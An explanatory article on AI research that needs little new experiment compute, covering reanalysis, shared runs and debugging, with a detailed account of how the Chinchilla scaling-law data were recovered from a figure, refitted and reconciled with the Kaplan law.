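# AI research that needs little new compute: reanalysis, shared runs and debugging

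## Which research tasks need little new compute

AI research depends mainly on the work of researchers and the computing power (compute) they use to train and test models. Often the only way to find out whether an idea works is to train a model with it, and then the amount of compute available limits how fast the research can go. But more compute helps little with some tasks, such as refitting data that others have published, studying the records of past training, using one set of trained models to study many questions, checking code before launching it, and working out why a job failed.

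Such tasks matter because developing a model takes far more compute than the final training of the released version. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. The exact shares are uncertain, but final training is a minority of the spending at all three companies. Spending has since grown. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

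### Basic terms

A language model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. There are often billions of them. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A run is one training of one model with fixed settings. The loss measures the model's error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and a run's compute is its total number of FLOPs. A log records a run's settings, losses, errors and hardware events. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data or compute. Researchers fit it to small runs to forecast the loss of a large run before starting it.

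*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a modest project in which an AI agent spent about ten weeks trying out network designs. The agent submitted roughly 150 jobs, which used some 2,400 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips used for most training. A tracking service stored the metrics of every run, and the log included the hypotheses that the agent had rejected, so someone with a new question about those designs could start from these records.

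Denain and Wu convert FLOP into money with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. The H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 25% utilization it performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Both the utilization and the hourly price are within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary training. Cost is inversely proportional to utilization, so every hour a chip spends waiting or repeating a failed job makes a result more expensive.

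### A test, and three ways to pass it

A research task is compute-light if doubling the compute available for its experiments, with everything else held constant, would add little to the value of the result. Refitting a published formula is compute-light because the fit runs on a laptop and a second laptop wouldn't improve it. Comparing two training methods for large models is not, because researchers could use the extra compute to try larger models or repeat each run to see how much of the difference is chance.

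Extra compute here means compute for the task itself, not for the whole laboratory. A colleague who reads through code before a run is launched has no use for more GPUs, although her reading matters more in a laboratory that launches bigger runs.

Reanalysis needs little new compute because it draws new conclusions from the results of earlier runs, without training new models. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this as part of *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI models design experiments. After their main runs, they took 1,173 finished experiments, whose scores were already on file, and had various models predict each score from the experiment's description and the experiments before it. They also wanted to know how accurate a prediction could possibly be, given that repeating the same training gives slightly different scores. Reanalysis couldn't answer that because nobody had recorded the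 variation, so they ran 24 of the experiments again, nine times each.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) presents interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who differed on how much old data can offer. One argued that past experiments give only limited guidance on where to go next, while another suggested that AI models could review the entire research literature, which no human can. The first argument applies less to reanalysis that corrects a published result, because the old data are what is being checked.

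Another way to reduce the compute needed per question is to use the same runs for many questions. If a set of runs takes C GPU-hours and each question takes a small additional amount, a, for analysis, then n questions take an average of C/n + a GPU-hours each. For example, if 2,400 GPU-hours of runs are used for twenty questions, each question's share of the runs is 120 GPU-hours. The original runs don't qualify as research that needs little new compute, but work on a twenty-first question does if the runs contain its answer.

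The remaining way is to prevent waste. If a check has a one-in-twenty chance of catching a fault that would spoil a run of 1,000 GPU-hours, it saves 50 GPU-hours on average, and the check itself may need none. Denain and Wu note that failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs all lower the utilization of research hardware. In early 2024, five Forethought interviewees guessed how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if experiments never had bugs. One guessed 5%, another 30%, a third a factor of 1.5 to 2, and the other two a factor of 2 to 5. The guesses may differ partly because some interviewees counted an experiment that answers a misguided question as a bug.

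### Experiment compute and inference compute

Experiment compute is the computing researchers use to train and test models to answer research questions. Inference compute is used to run finished models, including AI systems that work as researchers. Both may use the same chips, so they are distinguished by purpose. When an AI agent reads a log and analyzes it, it uses inference compute. Running a model on a benchmark to find out how good it is counts as experiment compute, because the model is being studied.

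A task can need little compute for training and a lot for inference, or the reverse. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to know whether the solutions in their study contained new ideas, so they had a model classify 540 of them. This required no training but used a good deal of inference, since the model could take up to 100 turns and search the web before it classified each solution. It found none with a newly invented component.

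The split between spending on the AI researcher and spending on its experiments differs greatly from one project to another. In TasteVal, each attempt at a task had a budget of 40 hours on one H100 GPU, which did not include the AI researcher's tokens. An attempt by the best model, Opus 5.5, cost $282 on average. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, a full GPU budget comes to $100, so most of the money went to the models that designed, coded and monitored the experiments. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an AI agent revised software that writes strategies for games of cooperation. The paper puts the agent's reading at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per round, against 5,000 to 10,000 for each evaluation, so the agent was the largest expense there too. In materials science, by contrast, *MatHarness* (2026) estimates the model calls of an automated study at tens of dollars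 at most, while the physical simulations took on the order of 100 to 1,000 GPU-hours.

Figures for whole companies are rougher. AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That share may include more than inference. In the *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company uses 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

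Inference can also replace experiments to some extent. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of the model Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It wrote down numerical predictions in advance, set conditions for stopping a run early and searched the literature more widely. It was 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute as the same model without the rule, at 53% more total cost. The confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the rule may not have improved efficiency. Still, across four settings the model's efficiency rose with the number of tokens it used. Below, "compute-light" refers only to experiment compute, and such work can still be expensive.

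### Why writing experiment code is a special case

A person or a model can write the code for an experiment with almost no experiment compute, but this work doesn't count as compute-light because its value depends on running the code. Nobody learns anything from the code until then. If experiments that are already coded are waiting for GPUs, a new one joins the queue, and its value depends on how soon the queue moves. Doubling the compute would make more of the code useful.

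The distinction matters in practice because coding takes up so much of the work. The eight researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) said it was slower than forming hypotheses. Much of that coding now takes people little time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, and carrying out an experiment takes almost no human time, though it still requires compute. In 2024, one of Forethought's interviewees already had a backlog of experiments waiting for hardware, and faster coding mostly makes such a backlog longer.

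Small experiments are a partial exception. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time usually limits these experiments more than compute does, so faster coding should produce more results on the same hardware, at least until the experiments together use a lot of compute. However, results from small experiments do not always carry over to large models. Some code, such as a script that reads old logs or checks a configuration file for contradictions, is useful without any training run and needs only an ordinary computer.

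### Three hard cases

Scoring an old checkpoint on a new benchmark requires running the model but not training it. Processing a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to process a benchmark of 10,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each. That is about ten minutes on one GPU at the rate above, and less than an hour even at a fifth of that rate. More compute would hardly improve the answer. The task is no longer compute-light when the benchmark consists of long experiments. TasteVal, for example, scores 20 finished models, with six attempts per task on up to eight tasks, which would have taken close to 38,000 GPU-hours if every attempt had used its full budget.

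Research on the internals of released models varies in how much compute it needs. A researcher who compares weights directly, or traces how a model handles a few dozen prompts, needs little more than enough memory to load the model. Other methods train an auxiliary network on the model's internal activity, over very many tokens, to break that activity into parts that humans can interpret. With twice the compute, that network could be larger or see more data, and would probably give better results. The test therefore has to be applied to each method rather than to interpretability as a whole.

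The compute needed to find a bug by rerunning a job depends on how long the job must run before the fault appears. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude changed one environment setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix in about two hours; the company estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research* found that jobs which failed within seconds of starting added almost nothing to its total compute. With faults like these, extra GPUs would let an engineer try several settings at once, which saves time but doesn't change the diagnosis. If a fault appears only after a week of training, each attempt to reproduce it may take another week. Silent errors, which spoil the result without stopping the run, are worse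 still because the engineer may have no crash to reproduce. In that case, reading the code and logs often takes less compute than rerunning the job.

### More researchers, the same compute

In Forethought's interviews, researchers imagined each employee of their company replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast. Labor would grow 900-fold, while compute would keep growing at its usual rate. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Tadepalli (2026) gives the general reason in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*: without compute, researchers cannot find out which of their ideas work.

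That holds for ideas that need a new run, but much less for a refit, a question that old checkpoints can answer, or a fault that someone can find by reading. Assuming a fixed compute budget makes it possible to see what labor adds by itself, although companies' actual budgets are far from fixed, as Josh You shows in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If experiment compute stayed the same and the number of researchers, human or AI, multiplied, how much useful work would there be for them?

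## Refitting a published scaling law: the Chinchilla data recovered from a figure

Researchers can check a published scaling law without new training runs if they can get the data behind it. The best-known example is the Chinchilla law, which AI companies have used to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. In 2024, four researchers recovered much of its data from a figure in the original paper, refitted the formula and found that the published coefficients were wrong.

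Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. A larger model needs more compute per token, so the same budget covers fewer tokens. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

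### Three methods and one formula

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. For the training-curve method, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, then found which run had reached the lowest loss at every amount of compute. For the IsoFLOP method, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. At a given budget, a plot of final loss against the logarithm of model size forms a valley, because small models can't learn enough and very large ones see too little data. They fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size. For the parametric method, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

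L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data.

The best split for a budget C follows from this formula and the usual approximation C = 6ND. (Training adds four FLOP per parameter to the two needed to process each token.) With C fixed, a model that is 1% larger must train on about 1% fewer tokens. At the best split, the gain from size and the loss from data cancel out, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N and D gives:

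N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (C/6)^b / G

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

The optimal number of tokens per parameter is therefore (C/6)^(b − a) / G². It stays the same at every compute budget only if α equals β, and it rises with compute if α is larger than β.

All three methods estimate a, the exponent for model size. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.50 from training curves, 0.49 from IsoFLOP valleys and 0.46 from the parametric formula, all well below the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported in 2020. The small difference between 0.46 and 0.49 has a larger effect at larger scales. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the IsoFLOP method gives 26.5 trillion training tokens and the parametric method gives 94.1 trillion.

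### Recovering the runs from the figure

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' parametric fit without a table of losses. Hoffmann and colleagues never released the raw IsoFLOP results, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, but their paper contains a scatter plot in which each dot is a run. A dot's horizontal position shows the run's compute, its height shows the model size, and its color shows the loss.

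The plot is a vector graphic, so the file lists the coordinates and color of every dot instead of storing pixels. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the PDF to SVG, a text format for such graphics, and wrote a script to read each dot's position and color. They used the positions of the axis labels to convert the coordinates into FLOP and parameter counts. To get the losses, they matched each dot's color to the plot's color bar, which runs from 2.00 to 5.00 on a logarithmic scale. The number of tokens D follows from the FLOP C and the parameter count N, as D = C/(6N).

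Two steps in this process lose precision. The color bar has only 256 shades, so the losses are accurate to about 0.01. The vertical axis has no tick marks, so the team had to assume that the middle of each label marks its value.

The script found 245 dots. Five of them, near 10^19 FLOP, had losses up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar compute. These models were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the formula fits them badly. Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of the main fit, which used the remaining 240.

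### Fitting the formula again

They then followed the procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues describe. For each run, r is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the actual loss. The Huber loss turns r into a penalty, which is r²/2 when |r| is at most a threshold δ, and δ × (|r| − δ/2) when it is larger. Above the threshold, the penalty grows linearly with the error instead of with its square, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. The threshold was 0.001, or about 0.1% of the loss. Reading the colors introduces errors larger than that, so most runs probably fell in the linear range.

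An optimizer adjusts the coefficients step by step to find the values with the smallest total penalty. It can stop at values that are better than any nearby but not the best overall. The usual remedy is to run it from many starting points, here a grid of 4,500 combinations, and keep the best result.

Besiroglu and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure uncertainty. They drew 240 runs at random from their 240, putting each one back after drawing it, so some runs appeared more than once and others not at all. They fitted the formula to this sample and repeated the process 4,000 times. The spread of the results gives the standard errors below.

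| Coefficient | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

B changed fivefold, but this change alone is not statistically significant. Over the range of the data, a larger constant B with a larger exponent β gives nearly the same curve. The coefficients therefore need a joint test that accounts for how they vary together across the bootstrap samples. If the unrounded original values were correct, the chance of a difference this large in that test would be below 10^-48.

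The coefficients as printed also give residuals, the differences between actual and predicted losses, that are not centered on zero, so the formula is wrong in a consistent direction. The refit came closer to the actual loss for 90% of the runs.

### Rounding and an optimizer that stopped early

Most of the poor fit comes from rounding. The unrounded coefficients are in comments in the source file of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, which give β as 0.2849 instead of the printed 0.28. Because β is the exponent of a very large number, the number of training tokens, even this small change affects the predicted loss. For a run on 10^11 tokens, the printed formula overstates the data term of the loss by 13%, since (10^11)^0.0049 is about 1.13.

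Besiroglu and colleagues compared the fits using log-likelihood, a score that is higher when a formula makes the observed data more probable. The printed coefficients scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refit 880. Rounding explains nearly nine tenths of the gap between the printed coefficients and the refit, but the remaining 42 points are still far more than chance would produce.

That remainder comes from the optimizer. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses of their runs instead of adding them up. The same coefficients minimize the sum and the average, but their optimizer stops when the improvement from further steps falls below a fixed threshold. Averaging over more than 400 runs made every improvement more than 400 times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before it reached the best coefficients. Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this after the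 first version of the replication appeared.

### Why the intervals would have needed 600,000 runs

The published confidence intervals were a warning sign that any reader could have noticed.

| Method | Exponent a | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| IsoFLOP | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Parametric, original | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |
| Parametric, refit | 0.513 | 0.490 to 0.536 |

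The original 80% interval for a from the parametric method is only 0.001 wide and doesn't contain the method's own estimate. In the refit, the standard error of a is 0.018, so an 80% interval is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018, or about 0.05, wide. This is 50 times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so the published width would require 50² = 2,500 times as many runs as the refit's 240. That is 600,000 runs (about 500,000 without rounding the width up to 0.05), while Hoffmann and colleagues had between 400 and 500.

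The optimizer also stopped early in each bootstrap fit, so the coefficients barely moved from their starting values and every sample gave almost the same estimates. This made the confidence intervals too narrow to reflect the uncertainty in the scaling law.

The number of existing runs limits how precise a refit can be. To halve the uncertainty of their estimate, Besiroglu and colleagues would need about four times as many runs, and the additional runs would take experiment compute.

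### What the corrected formula changes

The practical effect can be seen at Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, where C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With the unrounded original coefficients, αA/βB is 137.9/117.0 = 1.178, so G is 1.178^(1/0.6241) = 1.30, and a is 0.4565. The best model size is therefore 1.30 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.4565, or 40 billion parameters. Dividing 9.6 × 10^22 by that size gives 2.4 trillion tokens. With the refit's coefficients, αA/βB is 167.6/762.9 = 0.220, G is 0.120 and a is 0.5126.

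| Coefficients | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Original, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Chinchilla as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

After the refit, the parametric method agrees with the other two methods and with the Chinchilla model itself. The earlier disagreement therefore came from the faulty fit and isn't evidence that the formula has the wrong form.

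Besiroglu and colleagues put the original law's ratio at approximately 70 tokens per parameter, not 59. They don't state the compute budget, which affects the ratio. Under the original law α exceeds β, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the best ratio by 22%. The best model size under that law reaches Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters at 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the compute that Chinchilla used, and the ratio there is 66. The figure of 70 therefore probably refers to a model of Chinchilla's size rather than to its budget.

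If the refit is correct, a developer who split Gopher's compute budget according to the unrounded original law would end with a loss of 1.978 instead of 1.974. With the correct split, the developer could reach 1.978 with 11% less compute. For a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of the run for Meta's Llama 3 405B, the correct split would match the original law's loss with 21% less compute.

The faulty coefficients did not harm Chinchilla itself, because Hoffmann and colleagues had put the best size for its budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters and trained at the upper end. They did more harm in later work, because the parametric formula predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data, not only the best one. This makes it the natural tool for planning a smaller model that is trained for longer and is cheaper to run. In a summary for the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu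 and colleagues listed work that had relied on the old values, including an analysis of how to trade training cost against the cost of serving users, an estimate of the carbon footprint of training, a widely read blog post on whether developers might run out of training data, and several of Epoch's own papers.

### Did the replicators misread the figure?

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a post on his blog Shape of Code, Derek Jones repeated the extraction from the original PDF instead of an SVG copy. His compute values matched the replicators' to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed from theirs by about 10%. He concluded that they had misjudged the height of the axis labels.

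His own reference point was a dashed line next to the label "40B". After an exchange with Besiroglu and Erdil, he looked at the figure's other panel and found that the line is at 39.554 billion. On a logarithmic axis, that small difference stretches the whole scale enough to explain the 10%. The replicators' label positions agree with the new value. They placed 100 billion at a height of 26.872 and 10 billion at 124.290, so the dashed line, at 66.113, is 40.3% of the way from 100 billion to 10 billion, which on a logarithmic scale is 39.55 billion. The original label positions were probably right, though the post still lists "corrected" ones.

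Using the disputed sizes would have made little difference. With them, Jones's direct fit gave the same α and β to two decimal places, and his bootstrap estimate of each coefficient shifted by about one standard error or less.

### What scaling-law papers leave out

Besiroglu and colleagues had a vector figure, comments in a source file and a reply from an original author to work with. Most papers give a checker less. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and drew up a checklist of what such a paper should report. The table lists the main items and their counts.

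| Item | What a checker should look for | Papers that report it, of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | A formula with fitted numbers | 45 |
| Training setup | Number and sizes of models, data, learning rates, and whether settings change with scale | 40 |
| Variables | How the authors counted parameters, tokens and compute | 36 |
| Evaluation | The metric, the test data and the checkpoints used | 29 |
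| Curve fitting | The penalty, the optimizer and its settings, the starting values, any runs left out | 28 |
| Analysis code | A working script for the fit | 19 |
| Scores or checkpoints | The numbers behind the fit, or the models to produce them | 17 |

Two thirds of the papers thus provide neither scores nor checkpoints, so anyone who wants to refit their laws needs a figure clear enough to read the data from. The Chinchilla case suggests adding two items to the list: enough decimal places in the exponents, and evidence that the optimizer had finished.

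Li and colleagues also refitted the 245 recovered points under different fitting choices. When they started the optimizer from Hoffmann and colleagues' published coefficients, it settled on almost the same values, although a search from the full grid of starting points found a better fit. The published coefficients are an obvious place to start, so a replicator could mistake this result for confirmation.

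The choice of runs also mattered. Li and colleagues fitted the law to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, then to runs with at least 22. For budgets above 10^22 FLOP, the estimated best ratio was below 18 in the first fit and above 22 in the second. A refit can't reliably find an optimum outside the range of the original runs. Changing the penalty had less effect, though the recommendations still varied widely.

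### Later tests of the 20-to-1 rule

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Chinchilla result as reproduced and robust to sizable errors. The evidence mostly supports that description for the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper do not match the models' dimensions. The counts for all 50 models in the table differ from those given by a standard formula, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Changing one factor in that formula from 4 to 5 reproduces 44 of the 50 reported counts. But when they refitted the law with each set of counts, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20.

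They then deliberately distorted the counts to see which errors would matter. If every count is wrong by the same factor, the fitted A compensates and α hardly changes. The best ratio shifts but stays constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model distorts the fit more, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Over the range they tested, α went from 0.199 to 0.481, and the best ratio rose or fell with compute. Stretching or compressing the scale of model sizes has a similar effect. Jones's disputed axis was an error of this type, but a stretch of only 1.2% would change α by about 0.004, a fifth of its standard error.

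The five outliers are a more serious concern. In an appendix, Besiroglu and colleagues repeated their fit with these runs included. They reported an exponent a of 0.512 and a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter, which would mean that leaving the runs out hardly matters. But the same table gives α as 0.345 and β as 0.452, which give an exponent of 0.567 instead. At Gopher's compute budget, the table's coefficients give an optimal model with 123 billion parameters and only 6 tokens per parameter.

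An independent fit supports the lower ratio. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted the 217 recovered runs below 10^21 FLOP to check their software against another package. Their values of *a* range from 0.557 to 0.567, which means 6 to 8 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget. The similarity to the lower ratio suggests that their 217 runs include the outliers.

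Leaving out the five runs is reasonable, since nobody would plan a large model with 0.4 tokens per parameter, but the agreement with the 20-to-1 rule depends on it. That agreement also weakens at larger scales. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, even without the outliers, ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter are consistent with their fit at 10^26 FLOP. At least six groups have now analyzed these 245 points, and further analysis of them is unlikely to narrow that range much.

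### Bias in the IsoFLOP method

Replicators had questioned the parametric method because it disagreed with the other two. Czech and colleagues found a problem with the IsoFLOP method, which DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and others have used to plan models. The method fits a parabola to the loss curve, but the curve is parabolic only very near its lowest point. If α and β differ, one side of the curve is steeper, and the fitted parabola puts the minimum too far toward the gentler side. The error appears even in noise-free data.

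The size of the error depends on how widely the runs are spread around the optimal model size. Czech and colleagues generated artificial runs from the original Chinchilla formula and extrapolated to 10^24 FLOP. When model sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, the predicted number of tokens was 0.3% too low. When they ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum, it was about 5% too low. The percentage error is the same at every budget, so the exponent is correct and only the constant is wrong.

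Runs that aren't centered on the best model size cause a different problem. Researchers have to guess that size before they train, and if their guesses drift further off as budgets grow, the exponent itself comes out wrong. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

To estimate the cost, they recovered the Llama 3 runs from a figure, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with the Chinchilla data. The IsoFLOP method gave about 60% more training tokens than a direct fit of the formula. At the scale of Llama 3 405B, that split would waste 6.5% of the compute, which they price at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. The dollar figure looks too low, because it would be about $2.8 million at the 50% utilization and $2 an hour that they assume and the H100's usual peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Most of the waste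 disappeared when they removed off-center runs and budgets without a clear valley, so it came mainly from the placement of the runs.

All of this assumes that developers want the compute-optimal split, but for smaller models they usually don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer takes little compute to run. Czech and colleagues therefore limit their warning to the largest models, which companies still often train near the optimum.

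For those models they recommend fitting the formula directly, but with the optimizer searching over only α and β. Once those two are fixed, ordinary least squares gives E, A and B exactly, and two numbers are few enough to check on a fine grid. This change also guards against the early stop. In one of their tests, the penalty was extremely sensitive to α and β but almost flat in A and B. When the penalty has that shape, an optimizer that adjusts all five coefficients together can improve the exponents and meet its stopping rule before the constants have converged.

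## Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws disagreed

After the refit, the three Chinchilla methods agree with each other, but they still conflict with an older law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found about C^0.50. In 2024, two groups explained most of the difference, one almost entirely by calculation and the other by analyzing more than 900 small training runs.

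### What the two exponents mean in practice

Suppose a developer has 100 times as much compute as before. The best model is about 29 times as large under the Kaplan law (100^0.73) and 10 times as large under the Chinchilla law (100^0.50). Since C = 6ND, the training data grows by a factor of 3.5 under the Kaplan law and 10 under the Chinchilla law.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and their law influenced later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

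The gap between the laws widens with scale. Kaplan and colleagues' fitted formula is

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C / (8.64 × 10^19))^0.73

At Gopher's compute budget, the Kaplan split gives about 800 billion parameters and leaves enough compute for only 120 billion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. To measure the compute wasted by such a mismatch, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) divides the budget by the compute that the Chinchilla split would need to reach the same loss. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the ratio here is about 6.6, so the Kaplan split would waste about 85% of the compute. This figure is rough because the Chinchilla formula fits badly with so few tokens per parameter.

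### The learning-rate explanation

The learning rate sets the size of the small steps in which training changes a model's weights. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a short warmup, then lower it gradually during a decay phase. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for nearly all their runs, with a 3,000-step warmup and a decay that ended after 250,000 steps, or 131 billion tokens. To find out how well a model did with less data, they used its loss from partway through the run.

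Hoffmann and colleagues thought that using losses measured partway through training runs had helped to push Kaplan's exponent up. At that point the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be if the decay had ended there. This makes training on less data look less effective than it is. They showed that a mismatched decay raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the exponent. They also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

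### A derivation from published formulas

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, looked instead at how the two studies counted parameters. A language model has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Hoffmann and colleagues included this table in the model's size. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because models with different numbers of layers fell on a single trend only without it.

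The choice hardly matters for a large model, but the table makes up most of a very small one. If a model's depth grows in proportion to its width, its other parameters grow with the cube of the width, while the table grows only with the width itself. The size of the table is therefore proportional to the cube root of the number of other parameters, N:

total parameters = N + ωN^(1/3)

Pearce and Song estimated ω from the published dimensions of the Chinchilla models and got 47,491. When they also fitted the exponent, they got 0.34, close to the expected 1/3.

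They then put this expression into the Chinchilla formula for the loss and counted compute as Kaplan and colleagues had, without the embeddings:

L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B/(C/6N)^β

For each budget C, some value of N gives the lowest loss. These values do not follow a power law, so no single exponent describes them. The local exponent g, which is the slope of the curve at one point on a logarithmic plot, is given by

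1/g = 1 − (1/β) × (x + 1/9)/(x + 1/3) + ((1 + α)/β) × (x + 1/3)/(x + 1)

where x = N^(2/3)/ω. With the corrected coefficients, this works out as follows.

| Non-embedding parameters | Embeddings as a share of the model | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 99% | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 4.5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

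The exponent is high for small models because adding non-embedding parameters increases their total size relatively little. At 1 million non-embedding parameters, doubling them doubles the compute as Kaplan and colleagues counted it, but makes the whole model only 39% larger. With little compute, it is therefore better to use fewer non-embedding parameters and train on more tokens. This effect fades as models grow, so the best number of non-embedding parameters rises faster than the square root of compute until the effect is negligible.

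Kaplan and colleagues' models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, which covers most of the table. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 model sizes across that range and fitted a power law to the best models to find the single exponent that such a study would report. They got 0.78 with the corrected coefficients and 0.74 with the original ones. Both are close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported, although the formula used in the simulation gives roughly 0.5 for large models.

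The same method explains why the two papers differ on how fast loss falls with compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as C^−0.057, while in the corrected Chinchilla formula the reducible loss, L − E, falls as C^−0.178. Pearce and Song got an exponent of −0.069 from the Chinchilla formula by leaving out the embeddings, using small models and dropping E from the fitted curve, as Kaplan and colleagues had done.

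None of this required training a model. It also didn't depend on the 2024 refit, since the original coefficients give an even closer match. Anyone could have done the calculation when the Chinchilla paper appeared in 2022, but nobody looked into it for two years.

### Five very small runs

Pearce and Song also trained five models as a check, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and 262 or 524 million tokens each, and chose the best of four learning rates for each model. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. All 20 runs would take about ten minutes on one GPU at 25% utilization, though models this small use a GPU less efficiently than that.

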